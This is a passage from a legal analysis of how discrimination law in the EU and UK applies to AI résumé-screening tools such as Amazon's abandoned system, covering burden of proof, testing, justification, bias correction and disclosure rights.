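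The reasoning also applies to hiring. The Court drew partly on an earlier case in which it had condemned an opaque recruitment system because the opacity "prevented any form of supervision by the national court", according to an English summary published by Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, a Czech government department that dealt with European law. A résumé tool may be even more opaque, because Danfoss's managers presumably knew what they were rewarding, while an employer using a 50,000-word model may not.

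The burden of proof shifted in *Danfoss* because the pay system was opaque and the union also had figures on the pay of 157 employees. Colleagues can compare payslips, but job applicants seldom know one another, and a rejected woman has no obvious way to work out an average. *Danfoss* would help her a great deal, but only if she had the recommendation rates.

EU discrimination law does not entitle a claimant to demand the data or the model. When an Irish university turned Patrick Kelly down for a course, he asked for information about the other applicants so that he could show sex discrimination. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law gave him no specific right to it. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court took the same view of a job application. Meister, a Russian engineer born in 1961, had applied twice to a German company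 that wanted an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin, and wanted the file of whoever got the job. The Court held that she was not even entitled to know whether the company had hired anyone.

But it added that refusing "any access to information" may be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications yet never interviewed her. Germany's Federal Labour Court nevertheless rejected her claim in 2013.

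A woman rejected after a tool scored her should therefore ask precise questions before she sues, such as whether software scored her résumé and what share of women and men it recommended. A refusal ought to count for more when the employer has no good reason for it. Meister wanted a stranger's personal file, which an employer can decently keep private, but four totals identify nobody and reveal nothing about how the software works. The weak point is the word "any". An employer that replies with two pages about "skills-based matching" has given her some information, though none that she can use. (Other laws, such as those on data protection, may entitle her to more.)

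UK law is harder on claimants. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a Nigerian-born postman with qualifications in computing. He applied for more than 30 managerial and technical jobs at Royal Mail between December 2011 and February 2015, got none of them, and claimed race discrimination. Nobody who had dealt with his applications gave evidence. Royal Mail instead called two managers who described in general terms how it recruited.

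Mr Efobi argued that the wording of section 136 had relieved claimants of having to prove anything at the first stage, but the Court unanimously disagreed. A tribunal must consider evidence from both sides, but the claimant still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, facts from which the tribunal could infer discrimination. This may be closer to the EU's "reasonable suspicion" than it sounds, because the claimant has to show only that the tribunal could draw that inference, not that discrimination probably occurred.

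He also wanted the tribunal to infer from the absence of witnesses that the recruiters knew his race and that the successful candidates were of a different race. The Court held that tribunals should use common sense about absent witnesses, considering whether they were available, what they could have said and how much it mattered. The tribunal had made no legal error in declining to draw the inferences, which would not have been enough to shift the burden of proof anyway.

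Whether 30 rejections are enough depends on a suitable candidate's chance of getting each job, which is missing from the case. If that chance were 5%, independently for each job, 30 rejections in a row would happen 21% of the time. At 10%, it would be 4%. A woman relying on a series of rejections has the same difficulty.

*Efobi* would let an employer defend a résumé tool by calling a recruitment manager to describe the process, without calling the engineers. But an inference from the engineers' absence could help a claimant more than the inferences Mr Efobi wanted. Even if recruiters knew his race, it would not follow that they used it. If a tribunal inferred that the model penalised the word "women's", a female claimant would have established most of a prima facie case of direct discrimination. She would have to give the tribunal some reason to suspect that particular penalty, though, and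 the employer could answer by producing the model's weights.

Letwin and Rendall (2022), in *Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, criticise the Court for not squarely addressing whether there should be limits on the evidence a tribunal considers at the first stage. As they describe the result, tribunals cannot infer anything at that stage from an employer's explanation, or from the lack of one. An employer could therefore admit that nobody knows why its model gave the claimant two stars, which is a terrible explanation for rejecting her, and still win if she had not already proved enough from other sources. A refusal to release the recommendation rates is arguably different, since it withholds facts rather than an explanation, and the judgment leaves tribunals room to treat it differently.

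### Rulings on algorithms that stayed closed

Several courts and equality bodies have nonetheless ruled against algorithms they never saw. In an order of 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna found against the food delivery company Deliveroo in a case brought by three trade unions. It was probably the first European court ruling on discrimination by an algorithm. Deliveroo rated its riders on how reliably they turned up for sessions they had booked and how often they worked at peak times. The best-rated 15% could book the next week's work from 11 a.m. on Monday, another 25% from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. Riders who missed a booked session lost points whether they had overslept or were on strike.

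The unions relied on ordinary evidence. Deliveroo's standard contract and its website described the two ratings. A rider testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the top group, 13 to 17 in the middle group, and an hour or two in the last group. Deliveroo's own witness agreed that early access gave riders more choice.

One dispute did depend on how the algorithm worked. The unions said that riders lost points for cancelling a session less than 24 hours ahead, and Deliveroo denied it. Deliveroo never showed how it calculated the ratings. The judge held that the company had to prove this because it had easier access to the evidence, and she decided the point without that proof. Deliveroo's website warned riders that a late cancellation might lower their statistics. After late cancellations, the rider's reliability score had fallen from 86% to 81%, and the rider had dropped into the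 last group. The company's witness first denied any effect and then conceded that one was possible. The judge found indirect discrimination and awarded the unions €50,000.

Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, calls the bans on discrimination a powerful way to make employers disclose their algorithms. Deliveroo did not disclose its algorithm, but withholding it did not help the company.

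The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) went further in a case against Foodinho, the Italian company behind the delivery service Glovo. The unions named no rider who had lost work. Foodinho objected that a court needs concrete facts, perhaps statistics, and should not rule on hypothetical discrimination. The judge replied that a real and concrete potential to discriminate was enough. Foodinho's score rewarded riders for the number of deliveries they had made in the previous 28 days and for working at dinner time on weekends and holidays. The judge found that this disadvantaged some riders because of disability, age or family circumstances, as well as Jewish riders who keep the Sabbath. The company argued that few sessions filled up, but the judge answered that the disadvantage existed even if it was rare.

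The unions lost their claim about face recognition, although they had figures to support it. The app allowed eight failed attempts to verify a rider's face in Palermo, 17 in Turin and 18 in L'Aquila. The judge did not consider this discrimination based on geographical origin, because riders in different cities were not competing with one another and the limit depended on where they worked, not where they came from. The judge also considered the limit a proportionate way to stop riders from illegally passing on their accounts.

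Both findings against the companies depended on rules that riders already knew and whose effects a judge could infer from the rules themselves. A striker misses shifts by definition, and an observant Jew cannot deliver pizza on a Friday evening or a Saturday. Nobody can infer in the same way how a tool that uses 50,000 résumé terms will affect women. Neither case concerned sex discrimination, either. The Bologna judge treated strikes as an expression of personal beliefs, and the Palermo judge relied on the same statute, which covers religion, beliefs, disability, age and sexual orientation. A woman suing over a résumé tool could still use the Bologna judge's approach to the missing formula, but she would first have to establish the disadvantage in some other way.

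A claimant can sometimes rely on general research. A Black student in Amsterdam complained that her university's exam software had trouble detecting her face and that she had to sit with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose opinions are not binding, presumed indirect race discrimination, based on her experience and on studies showing that such software tends to work less well on darker skin. The university then examined its exam records, and in October 2023 the institute accepted that the software had not discriminated against her, though it criticised the university's handling of her complaint.

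The case shows how a shifting burden of proof is supposed to work. The student never saw the software, but she had enough evidence to make the university examine data that only it could obtain, and the data supported the university. A job applicant could similarly use research on models that assess résumés, but she would have more trouble because studies of recent language models conflict on which sex the models favour, and findings about one model may not apply to another.

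The institute's opinion of 18 February 2025 on Facebook is closer to the Amazon case, since it concerned sex and access to jobs. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries and recorded who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across those countries, 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, went to men, and 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, went to women. The institute presumed indirect discrimination, and Meta, which owns Facebook, failed to rebut the presumption. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data about gender and did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes.

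Nobody had to explain the algorithm because the test measured what women and men were shown. The test did not separate the possible causes of the difference. Men may click on advertisements for mechanics more often, for example, and the algorithm learned from clicks. Failure to separate them would not have defeated the claim, just as the unknown reason for the gap did not defeat Mr Essop's. CNN (2025) also reported that Meta had changed its algorithm for such advertisements in the United States after lawsuits there, so Meta would have struggled to argue that nothing could be done.

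France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog found Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory, but Meta rejected the finding. Global Witness's tests had covered France too, so the French and Dutch decisions should perhaps not count as independent confirmations.

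Both bodies can only give opinions or recommendations about such discrimination, so their decisions do not bind an employment court. They do show what evidence can persuade a specialist body. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's notice of the Dutch opinion, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, the institute also applied national law based on EU equal treatment law, the same body of law that a rejected applicant would use.

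Sometimes the organisation using the software can't inspect it either. In the *Bridges* case, South Wales Police had scanned crowds with face recognition software, and the manufacturer would not reveal the training data because it considered it commercially confidential. The police could count the false alerts but could not say whether the software wrongly flagged a higher proportion of the women or ethnic minority people it scanned, because it deleted the images of everyone it did not match. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and that the manufacturer's confidentiality did not excuse this.

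The Court did not find that the software was biased, and the duty applies to public authorities, so a private employer could not lose a case on that ground alone. It would still be responsible for what its tool did. *Recruiter of computer?*, guidance from the Dutch College voor de Rechten van de Mens, tells employers that they are responsible if an algorithm discriminates, even by accident. An employer that bought software it could not inspect would also have no evidence to rebut a presumption of discrimination, because it could not say what the software had learned. Amazon wrote its own software, so it could not have blamed a supplier.

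### Sending in paired résumés

Global Witness could test Facebook because anyone can buy an advertisement there. The equivalent for hiring is to submit pairs of résumés that differ in one respect, which requires no access to the model. For example, one résumé might mention "captain, women's chess club" and the other "captain, chess club". Because the résumés are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in their results must come from the word "women's" and is evidence of direct discrimination.

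If a tool always gives the same text the same score and the tester can see the scores, one pair of résumés that differ only in the word shows whether the model penalises it in that résumé. But applicants usually see only whether they were invited, and because most are not, most pairs produce two rejections, which don't show whether there is a penalty. The table shows roughly how many pairs a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty if 10% of résumés without the word succeed.

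| What decides the invitation | Word cuts success from 10% to 5% | Word cuts success from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 160 pairs | 790 pairs |
| The score and a good deal of chance | 430 pairs | 13,500 pairs |

When the score alone decides, a penalty can only hurt the résumé with the word. Every pair with a split result then points the same way, and six such pairs are enough. If chance alone separated the two versions, all six would favour the same one only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). When a busy recruiter also has a say, some pairs will point the wrong way, and the tester needs many more. The usual formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

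n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 reflects the 80% chance of detection and the conventional 5% limit on false alarms. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting a penalty one-fifth as large takes around 30 times as many pairs.

A claimant could not send 430 pairs of near-identical résumés to one vacancy without attracting attention. Spreading them across vacancies would mean testing many models at once, and Amazon had about 500, each of which might have had its own weights. Near-identical résumés are also easy to catch, and Amazon reportedly kept a reduced version of the tool to remove duplicate profiles.

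Paired résumés would test only the words that someone thought to try. A tester who tried "women's" would learn nothing about "netball". The results also would not show that women did worse as a group. In the earlier formula for the ratio of women's success to men's, 1 − s × d, they measure only d, the harm that the word does to a résumé containing it. A claimant relying on indirect discrimination would need other evidence of s, the share of women who use the word.

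Testers are more useful as witnesses than as claimants. In *Kratzer* (2016), the EU court held that someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation is not seeking employment, so the discrimination directives do not protect them. A woman who really wanted the job could use a tester's results, provided that her own résumé contained the tested word and the same model had scored it.

Testing with paired résumés would not have worked on Amazon's tool. Outsiders did not know that it existed, and its scores appeared only on recruiters' screens. If recruiters never used the scores to evaluate anybody, as Amazon says, both résumés in a pair would have had the same outcome whatever their scores. The version meant to crawl the web did not take applications, so a tester would have had to plant false profiles online and wait for a call.

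A claimant can more easily test an employer's system if it uses a publicly available language model, because her expert can run the same model, as researchers have. The expert would still need the few lines of instructions the employer gave the model, since rewording them can change the answers, and the date on which it scored her, to identify the version. These details are much less to disclose than the training data, and an employer would find it hard to explain why it could not produce them.

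### Should the employer have to disprove discrimination?

In 2021 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, proposed reversing the burden of proof in discrimination claims about high-risk AI at work, as the lawyers Allen and Masters had recommended in the legal report behind the proposal. The employer would have to disprove discrimination without the worker first having to establish it. A woman would presumably still need to show that such a system had played a part in the decision.

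The proposal addresses a real problem. After *Efobi*, an employer that keeps no figures, calls no engineers as witnesses and tells applicants nothing is in a better position than one that audits its tool and publishes the results. If employers had to disprove discrimination, they would have a reason to keep records. Testing the tool would also fall to the party that can do it more easily. An employer can rescore a résumé in minutes, while an outsider might need hundreds of pairs of résumés to learn the same thing.

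An employer can find it hard to prove that a fair tool is fair. Suppose that a small employer's tool scores 80 men and 20 women and recommends 10% of each, eight men and two women. Although the rates are equal, the 95% confidence interval for women's chance of being recommended runs from less than a quarter of men's to more than four times men's. A court decides only what is more likely than not, so the employer might well win. It would still have to hire an expert to defend itself against an applicant who had no evidence beyond her rejection, and many employers would settle instead.

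The reversal would also treat software more severely than people. Nobody could inspect the reasoning of Royal Mail's recruiters, and Mr Efobi lost. If he could have won against a program on the same evidence, an employer would have a reason to go back to human recruiters, even if they were more biased and left fewer records. Employers would also argue over what counted as AI, since a weighted list of words is hardly more than a spreadsheet.

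Courts could meet most of these objections with a narrower rule that shifts the burden of proof when an employer uses a scoring system that applicants cannot understand and refuses to say how many women and men it scored and recommended. This goes beyond *Danfoss*, which required the woman to show the difference in average pay herself, and beyond *Meister*, which made a refusal only one factor among several. The rule would not need to define AI, since it could apply equally to a recruiter's private marking scheme. An employer with a fair tool could avoid the shift by disclosing the four numbers, and one with a small pool of applicants would not have to prove anything from them.

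## Could an employer justify such a tool?

An employer whose practice puts women at a particular disadvantage can still win by proving objective justification (the rough US counterpart is business necessity). Under EU law, the practice must be a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Judges may then weigh the practice's benefit to the employer against the harm it does. The UK test is much the same.

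### The employer's best case

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs at a company. If two recruiters each spent two minutes on every résumé, that would take 667 hours, or about four months of one person's full-time work. A model can rank the résumés in minutes. Suppose also that the employer has test results showing that the model predicts good hires accurately. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the case about part-time workers' pensions, the EU court accepted that a practice may be justified if it meets "a real need" of the business and is appropriate and necessary for that purpose.

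An employer would be safer describing its aim as finding good people quickly than as saving on recruiters' wages. Under the UK code of practice, as Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues quote it, efficiency may be a legitimate aim, but an employer "solely aiming to reduce costs cannot expect to satisfy the test". *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* also questions whether it is legitimate for software to infer a candidate's motivation. That doubt would apply to an employer that defended extra credit for the word "executed" as a way to find driven people.

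Some scholars think employers would usually succeed. Martínez-Ramil (2022) writes that most indirect discrimination by machine learning "will pass the proportionality test" of the EU court, a view Weerts and colleagues quote in a footnote. The paper, *Discriminatory algorithms. A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim?*, includes a case study of an automated recruitment tool.

Martínez-Ramil's *Is the EU human rights legal framework able to cope with discriminatory AI?* (2021) had already set out the reasoning, relying heavily on a 2018 article by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker. Martínez-Ramil thinks the employer's aim will rarely be a problem, and that a model is necessary unless a less discriminatory method is equally accurate. The EU court held in *Seymour-Smith* that "mere generalizations" about what a measure can achieve are not enough to show that it is suitable, but developers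 constantly measure the accuracy of their models, so an employer would have figures to offer. Removing bias from a model that relies on proxies may make it less accurate and cost money, so he expects a highly accurate model to pass.

He is less sure about models trained on biased data. Such a model may be less accurate in the real world, but a claimant would find that hard to show, while the employer could easily show that the model was accurate on the biased data. This prediction assumes that judges will accept the employer's accuracy figure, which they don't have to do, because the employer must prove justification.

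Other papers are more cautious. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) concludes that justification depends on all the circumstances and requires a nuanced test. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the lack of a clear rule as a weakness of discrimination law. Employers face this uncertainty too, since no accuracy score guarantees that a tool is lawful.

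### Accurate at predicting what?

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs and all 200 are qualified. Past recruiters picked 80 of the men and 40 of the women. The employer builds a model that reproduces these decisions perfectly, and tests it by comparing its choices with the recruiters'.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Picked by the recruiters | 80 | 40 | 120 |
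| Picked by the model | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model agrees with the recruiters | 100 | 100 | 200 (100%) |
| Model is right about who is qualified | 80 | 40 | 120 (60%) |
| Qualified people the model misses | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The employer can truthfully report 100% accuracy for both sexes, although the model misses 60 qualified women and 20 qualified men. A model that recognised everyone's qualifications would score only 60% on the same test, because its predictions would differ from the recruiters' decisions on those 80 people. The cause is measurement bias, since the recruiters' labels undervalued women. Weerts and colleagues similarly note that Amazon's tool was not necessarily less accurate for women than for men.

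The same flaw makes fairer models look worse than they are. Suppose the employer has room for 120 people, and a second model picks 60 men and 60 women, all of them qualified. The employer loses nothing. But the second model leaves out at least 20 men whom the recruiters picked and includes at least 20 women whom they rejected, so its measured accuracy is at most 80%. If a court required an alternative to match the first model's score, as Martínez-Ramil's version of necessity suggests, no model that treated women better than the recruiters did could qualify.

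A model is unlikely to copy recruiters perfectly, because some of their decisions are arbitrary. But an imperfect copy may be even worse for women. Suppose recruiters picked 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, with no other pattern to their choices. The most accurate model would pick every man and no women, matching the recruiters' decisions on 80 men and 60 women, or 70% of applicants. A model could get close to that accuracy with only a good proxy for sex.

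Checking how the new employees perform would not reveal the problem either. All 120 people the first model picked were qualified, and the employer might point out that they all did well, but it has no performance records for the 60 women the model missed. To learn about them, it would have to hire some people with low scores and see how they did, or give a sample of rejected applicants a test of the work itself.

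### New applicants and old data

Even a model trained on sound labels may perform worse in use than in testing. Weerts and colleagues point out that its accuracy may not carry over to people unlike those in its training data. Suppose a model correctly assesses 90% of men and 60% of women, and men make up nine-tenths of the test set. Its overall accuracy in the test is 87%. If the employer uses it on a pool that is half women, accuracy falls to 75%, even though the model is unchanged. Amazon's plan to crawl the web carried this risk, because people who had never applied might describe themselves differently from those who had.

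The world can also change after training ends, which computer scientists call concept drift. Amazon's training data covered ten years. Résumés from 2005 would have listed many technologies that employers no longer wanted and none of the newer ones. The significance of words can also change. If applicants of both sexes now use chatbots to polish their résumés, the word "executed" may no longer indicate much about an applicant.

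A claimant cannot detect any of these flaws from the accuracy figure alone. If the 80 men and 40 women had been the only qualified applicants, the model in the table would also have scored 100%, and that score would have been justified. To tell the two situations apart, she needs to know what the label recorded, who decided it, what they were told to look for, and whether anyone checked the people they rejected. She also needs to know who was in the test set and when the employer collected the data. Weerts and colleagues expect applicants without this information to struggle to show that a reported accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model works.

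The claimant can still ask what the model was accurate at predicting. If the answer is the employer's own past decisions, the employer has shown that the software agrees with its recruiters, not that it finds good workers. If the employer cannot answer, it has shown even less. A tribunal should give such an accuracy figure little weight, but it might well be impressed if a confident witness says the model is "94% accurate" and the claimant has no expert.

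### A tool that barely worked

If Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random, as Dastin's sources said, an employer probably couldn't justify it, and there would be no need to argue about labels. If 20 of 100 applicants are qualified, five chosen at random will include one qualified person on average. A tool that does no better is not a suitable way to find good people, however many résumés it processes.

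An employer might redefine its aim as cutting a large number of applications to a manageable number, which even a random tool can do. But a lottery would do this just as quickly without marking anyone down for captaining a women's chess club. The tool would then fail on necessity, even if the court required the alternative to be equally accurate.

The randomness would help the employer at an earlier stage, when the claimant has to prove a particular disadvantage, because noise in the scores shrinks the gap between men and women. A claimant might therefore have trouble challenging a tool that no employer could justify. The sources described the project as a whole, so some of the 500 models may have worked, and an employer could try to defend one of them with that model's own results.

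### Other ways to choose

According to Weerts and colleagues, proportionality requires an employer to use a less discriminatory alternative if one would achieve the same aim.

One alternative is structured human review, in which recruiters rate every résumé against the same written criteria. For 100 résumés, the figure mentioned by one of Dastin's sources, two recruiters each spending two minutes per résumé would need less than seven hours in total. An employer with so few applicants hardly seems to need a biased model. The argument for software is much stronger with 10,000 applicants.

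Human review isn't necessarily fairer, though. In the example, recruiters overlooked 60 qualified women. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* recommends comparing a model, as far as possible, with what would have happened without one. An employer whose tool narrowed the gap its recruiters used to produce would have a reasonable argument, unless a third method would have narrowed it further at little cost.

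The employer could also train the model to predict a better measure than past hiring decisions, such as a programmer's result on a short coding exercise marked without names. Or it could skip the model and give every applicant the exercise, since a computer can mark thousands of them. This resembles the reasoning in *Kalliri*, where the police could have tested fitness instead of measuring height. But tests can also disadvantage a group, as the Home Office's did in *Essop*, so the employer would have to check the results for this.

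Developers can also adjust the model itself. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (Kumar, Grosz and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for doing so, and Weerts and colleagues sort such methods by when they take effect.

A developer can change the data before training. A technique called massaging relabels borderline cases until both groups have the same success rate. In the example, the developer would mark 20 of the rejected women as picked and 20 of the picked men as rejected, so that 60 of each are picked.

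During training, a developer can add a penalty for unequal results, so that the computer minimises:

prediction error + λ × |men's selection rate − women's selection rate|

The larger the number λ, the more accuracy, as measured against the label, the computer will give up to close the gap.

After training, a developer can keep the scores unchanged and set different cut-offs for men and women. If women's scores follow the same bell curve as men's, but shifted half a standard deviation lower, lowering the women's cut-off by the same amount equalizes the selection rates.

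None of these methods tests whether the labels were wrong. They only make the results satisfy a chosen measure. Unlike demographic parity, equal opportunity as Kumar and colleagues define it takes qualifications into account, requiring that qualified women and qualified men have the same chance of a recommendation. If the developer takes past hiring decisions as proof of who was qualified, the model in the table already passes and needs no adjustment. In *Bias preservation in machine learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call measures that accept existing inequality in this way "bias preserving". They argue that EU discrimination law is meant to do more than prevent ongoing discrimination, so an employer that relies on such a measure may have to justify that choice as well.

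Kumar and colleagues found that most studies of fairness in recruitment software used private or artificial data. A claimant who says that an adjusted model would have worked for her employer can therefore seldom cite a reproducible result. The employer, however, could test the adjustment on its own data.

### May an employer correct its model?

Some corrections would directly discriminate against men. If an employer shortlists women with at least 3.5 stars and men with at least four, a man with 3.7 stars misses out because of his sex. The employer would have to show that this was lawful positive action, meaning a measure to help an under-represented or disadvantaged group.

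EU law allows positive action but does not require it, and the Court of Justice has been strict about quotas. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women for promotion where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar German rule because women would not get priority if reasons specific to an individual man "tilt the balance in his favour". The Court has been less strict about interviews. In *Badeck* (2000) it allowed the German state of Hesse to guarantee interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. An employer may therefore have more freedom to favour women with a tool that only decides whom to interview than with one that decides whom to hire.

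Kumar and colleagues describe a method that sets minimum and maximum shares for each group, so that a shortlist of five must include, for instance, two or three women. If used for final hiring decisions, this method looks very like the rigid quotas the Court rejected. Weerts and colleagues compare keeping different cut-offs for different groups lawful to walking a tightrope.

In the UK, section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only if that candidate is as qualified as the other. The preference must also be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group. A tool that applies a lower cut-off to every woman looks a lot like such a policy.

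Reject-option classification, which Weerts and colleagues mention, comes closer to what the law permits. It uses different cut-offs only for people near the original one. Candidates with 3.9 and 4.1 stars may be equally qualified, so preferring the woman resembles a tie-break. The software would still prefer her automatically, which was the problem in *Kalanke*. An employer would be safer if recruiters looked at everyone near the cut-off and could choose the man when something in his application justified it.

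If the employer knows that the scores undervalue women by half a star on average, it could argue that a woman with 3.5 stars is as good as a man with four, so a single cut-off would discriminate and separate ones would not. This is a serious argument, but separate cut-offs would still apply a group average to individuals, which the Court refused to let insurers do in *Test-Achats*.

Correcting the training is easier to defend. The developer uses information about sex to find and remove the bias, but the finished model scores every résumé by the same rule. If this removes the penalty for the word "women's", a man who coached a women's team benefits too. Men who would have ranked higher under the old model lose only an advantage that came from other people's mistakes. But Weerts and colleagues note that legal scholars have only recently begun to examine which of these techniques are lawful,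 so an employer cannot be certain that the one it uses is lawful.

An employer also shouldn't achieve equality by treating men worse. In the example, a model could pick only 40 men, which would equalise the rates without helping any women. Some fairness algorithms do this. Weerts and colleagues point out that it conflicts with *Milkova* (2017) and *Cresco* (2019), in which the EU court held that the disadvantaged group must receive what the favoured group has. *Cresco* was about a paid religious holiday, which an employer can extend to everyone. Jobs are scarcer, so some men will lose places whenever women gain them, but an employer can often lengthen a shortlist.

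### Testing with sensitive data

An employer has to measure a gap between groups of applicants before it can correct it, which means recording characteristics such as sex. Data protection law generally allows employers to record applicants' sex, though some worry that it doesn't. The EU's data protection regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but sex is not one of them. An employer therefore needs a lawful reason to record it, as it does for any personal data, but not a special exemption.

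An employer does need an exemption to test whether a tool treats, say, Black women worse than white women. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which classes hiring software as high-risk, originally gave an exemption only to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and the makers and users of other AI systems. An employer that buys a résumé tool can now rely on the exemption.

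The employer may process the data only if this is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be good enough. It must limit reuse of the data, protect it, for example by replacing names with codes, and control and document who sees it. It may not give other parties access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

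These conditions could cause problems in a lawsuit. The ban on access by others may stop an employer from sending applicants' ethnic origin to its software supplier, often the only party able to retrain the model. The duty to delete could also leave a claimant with no records to examine, though an employer could mostly avoid this problem by keeping the totals for each group.

The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. That is a fair worry about privacy, but for discrimination claims the bigger limitation may be that Article 4a does not require deployers to test for bias. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have moved the deadlines for the Act's main duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Meanwhile, an employer may choose not to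 test, but it will then have little evidence to offer if a court asks whether a less discriminatory model was available.

The AI Act is not UK law, but UK data protection law has its own exemption for monitoring equality of opportunity. In *Essop*, Lady Hale wrote that a wise employer would monitor how its practices affect different groups and look for ways to reduce any disparity.

### Would deleting the words have helped?

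Amazon's edits suggest good faith, which would not be a defence but could affect the remedy. If a UK employer discriminates indirectly without intending to, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards compensation.

The edits would weaken the employer's justification against women scored before they were made. The engineers were able to remove the penalties, and nobody has reported that this made the tool worse, so a less discriminatory version was available all along. Not knowing about the problem until 2015 would not justify the penalties, because justification depends on whether they were necessary.

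For women scored after the edits, much would depend on what else the company did. An employer would have good evidence that it had looked for alternatives if, after deleting the words, it measured how many women and men the new version recommended and kept working until the gap closed. If it simply assumed that the deletion had solved the problem, it would have shown mainly that it knew its model could learn to penalise women. Dastin did not report whether Amazon measured the effect of its edits. His sources knew that the models might find other ways to discriminate, and if managers also knew, they would find it hard to claim that they had no reason to check.

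Courts should be careful about using an employer's repair of a biased tool as evidence against the employer. If every repair counted as an admission of wrongdoing, employers would have a reason not to fix biased tools. It would be more sensible to treat a repair as proof that a better version was possible, without inferring bad faith from it.

### If the tool really is the best available

Suppose an employer meets all of these requirements, and 80 of every 100 people it hires with its model do well, compared with 75 of every 100 it hires with a coding exercise. Suppose also that women's chance of selection is 35% of men's under the model and 90% under the exercise. If no alternative finds good workers quite as well as the model, the court would have to decide whether five more good hires in every hundred justify that much harm to women.

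EU judges seldom reach this last step, and the case law does not establish how to weigh an employer's benefit against a group's disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues find some guidance in *YS v NK*, a case about large Austrian pensions. Advocate General Kokott thought that a less weighty justification was enough there because the new laws did not deepen inequality between men and women. By the same logic, an employer should need a stronger justification for a model that keeps women out of technical jobs. Five extra good hires might be enough for a hospital choosing surgeons, but probably not for a retailer choosing software developers, especially if the retailer could make up most of the difference by interviewing a few more people.

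## What information must employers hand over?

Several laws outside discrimination law require employers to disclose some information about the software they use to assess applicants. Data protection law lets people ask what data a company holds about them. Newer laws on AI and automated hiring require notices, records or audits, whether or not anyone asks. Of the laws described here, only New York City's makes employers publish how a tool's results differ between women and men, and few employers there seem to have published anything.

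### An applicant's own file

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets anyone ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data, and obtain a copy. A star rating attached to a named person's résumé is that person's personal data. The right applies however much weight recruiters gave the rating, including when the tool only advises them. The employer normally has a month to reply and can't charge for the first copy.

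A similar right existed in 2015, when the UK's Data Protection Act 1998 let people request their files for a fee of up to £10. A woman who had applied to Amazon in the UK might have received her rating if the company had stored it and the Act covered the processing. This was probably an outsider's best chance of discovering the tool. But she would have needed some reason to ask, and she could not have learned from a two-star rating that the word "women's" had lowered it, or how anyone else had scored.

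The plan to crawl the web brings in a different duty. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, even if they don't ask. There is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and an employer that collected millions of profiles could argue that contacting everyone would. If that argument failed, people who had never applied would learn about the search from the notices, but not how well women did in it.

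### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR gives people stronger rights against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. One of its examples is "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". An employer may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

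Employers owe the information "at least" for "solely" automated decisions. The word "solely" could exclude Amazon's tool, since its recruiters reportedly never relied on the rankings alone, but "at least" leaves some room to argue that employers owe the information in other cases too.

The EU court narrowed the exclusion in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. A recruiter can draw strongly on a ranking without relying on it alone. If Amazon's recruiters opened only the five best-rated résumés, the rating in effect decided the outcome for everyone else, but it probably didn't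 if they treated the list as one source of information among many.

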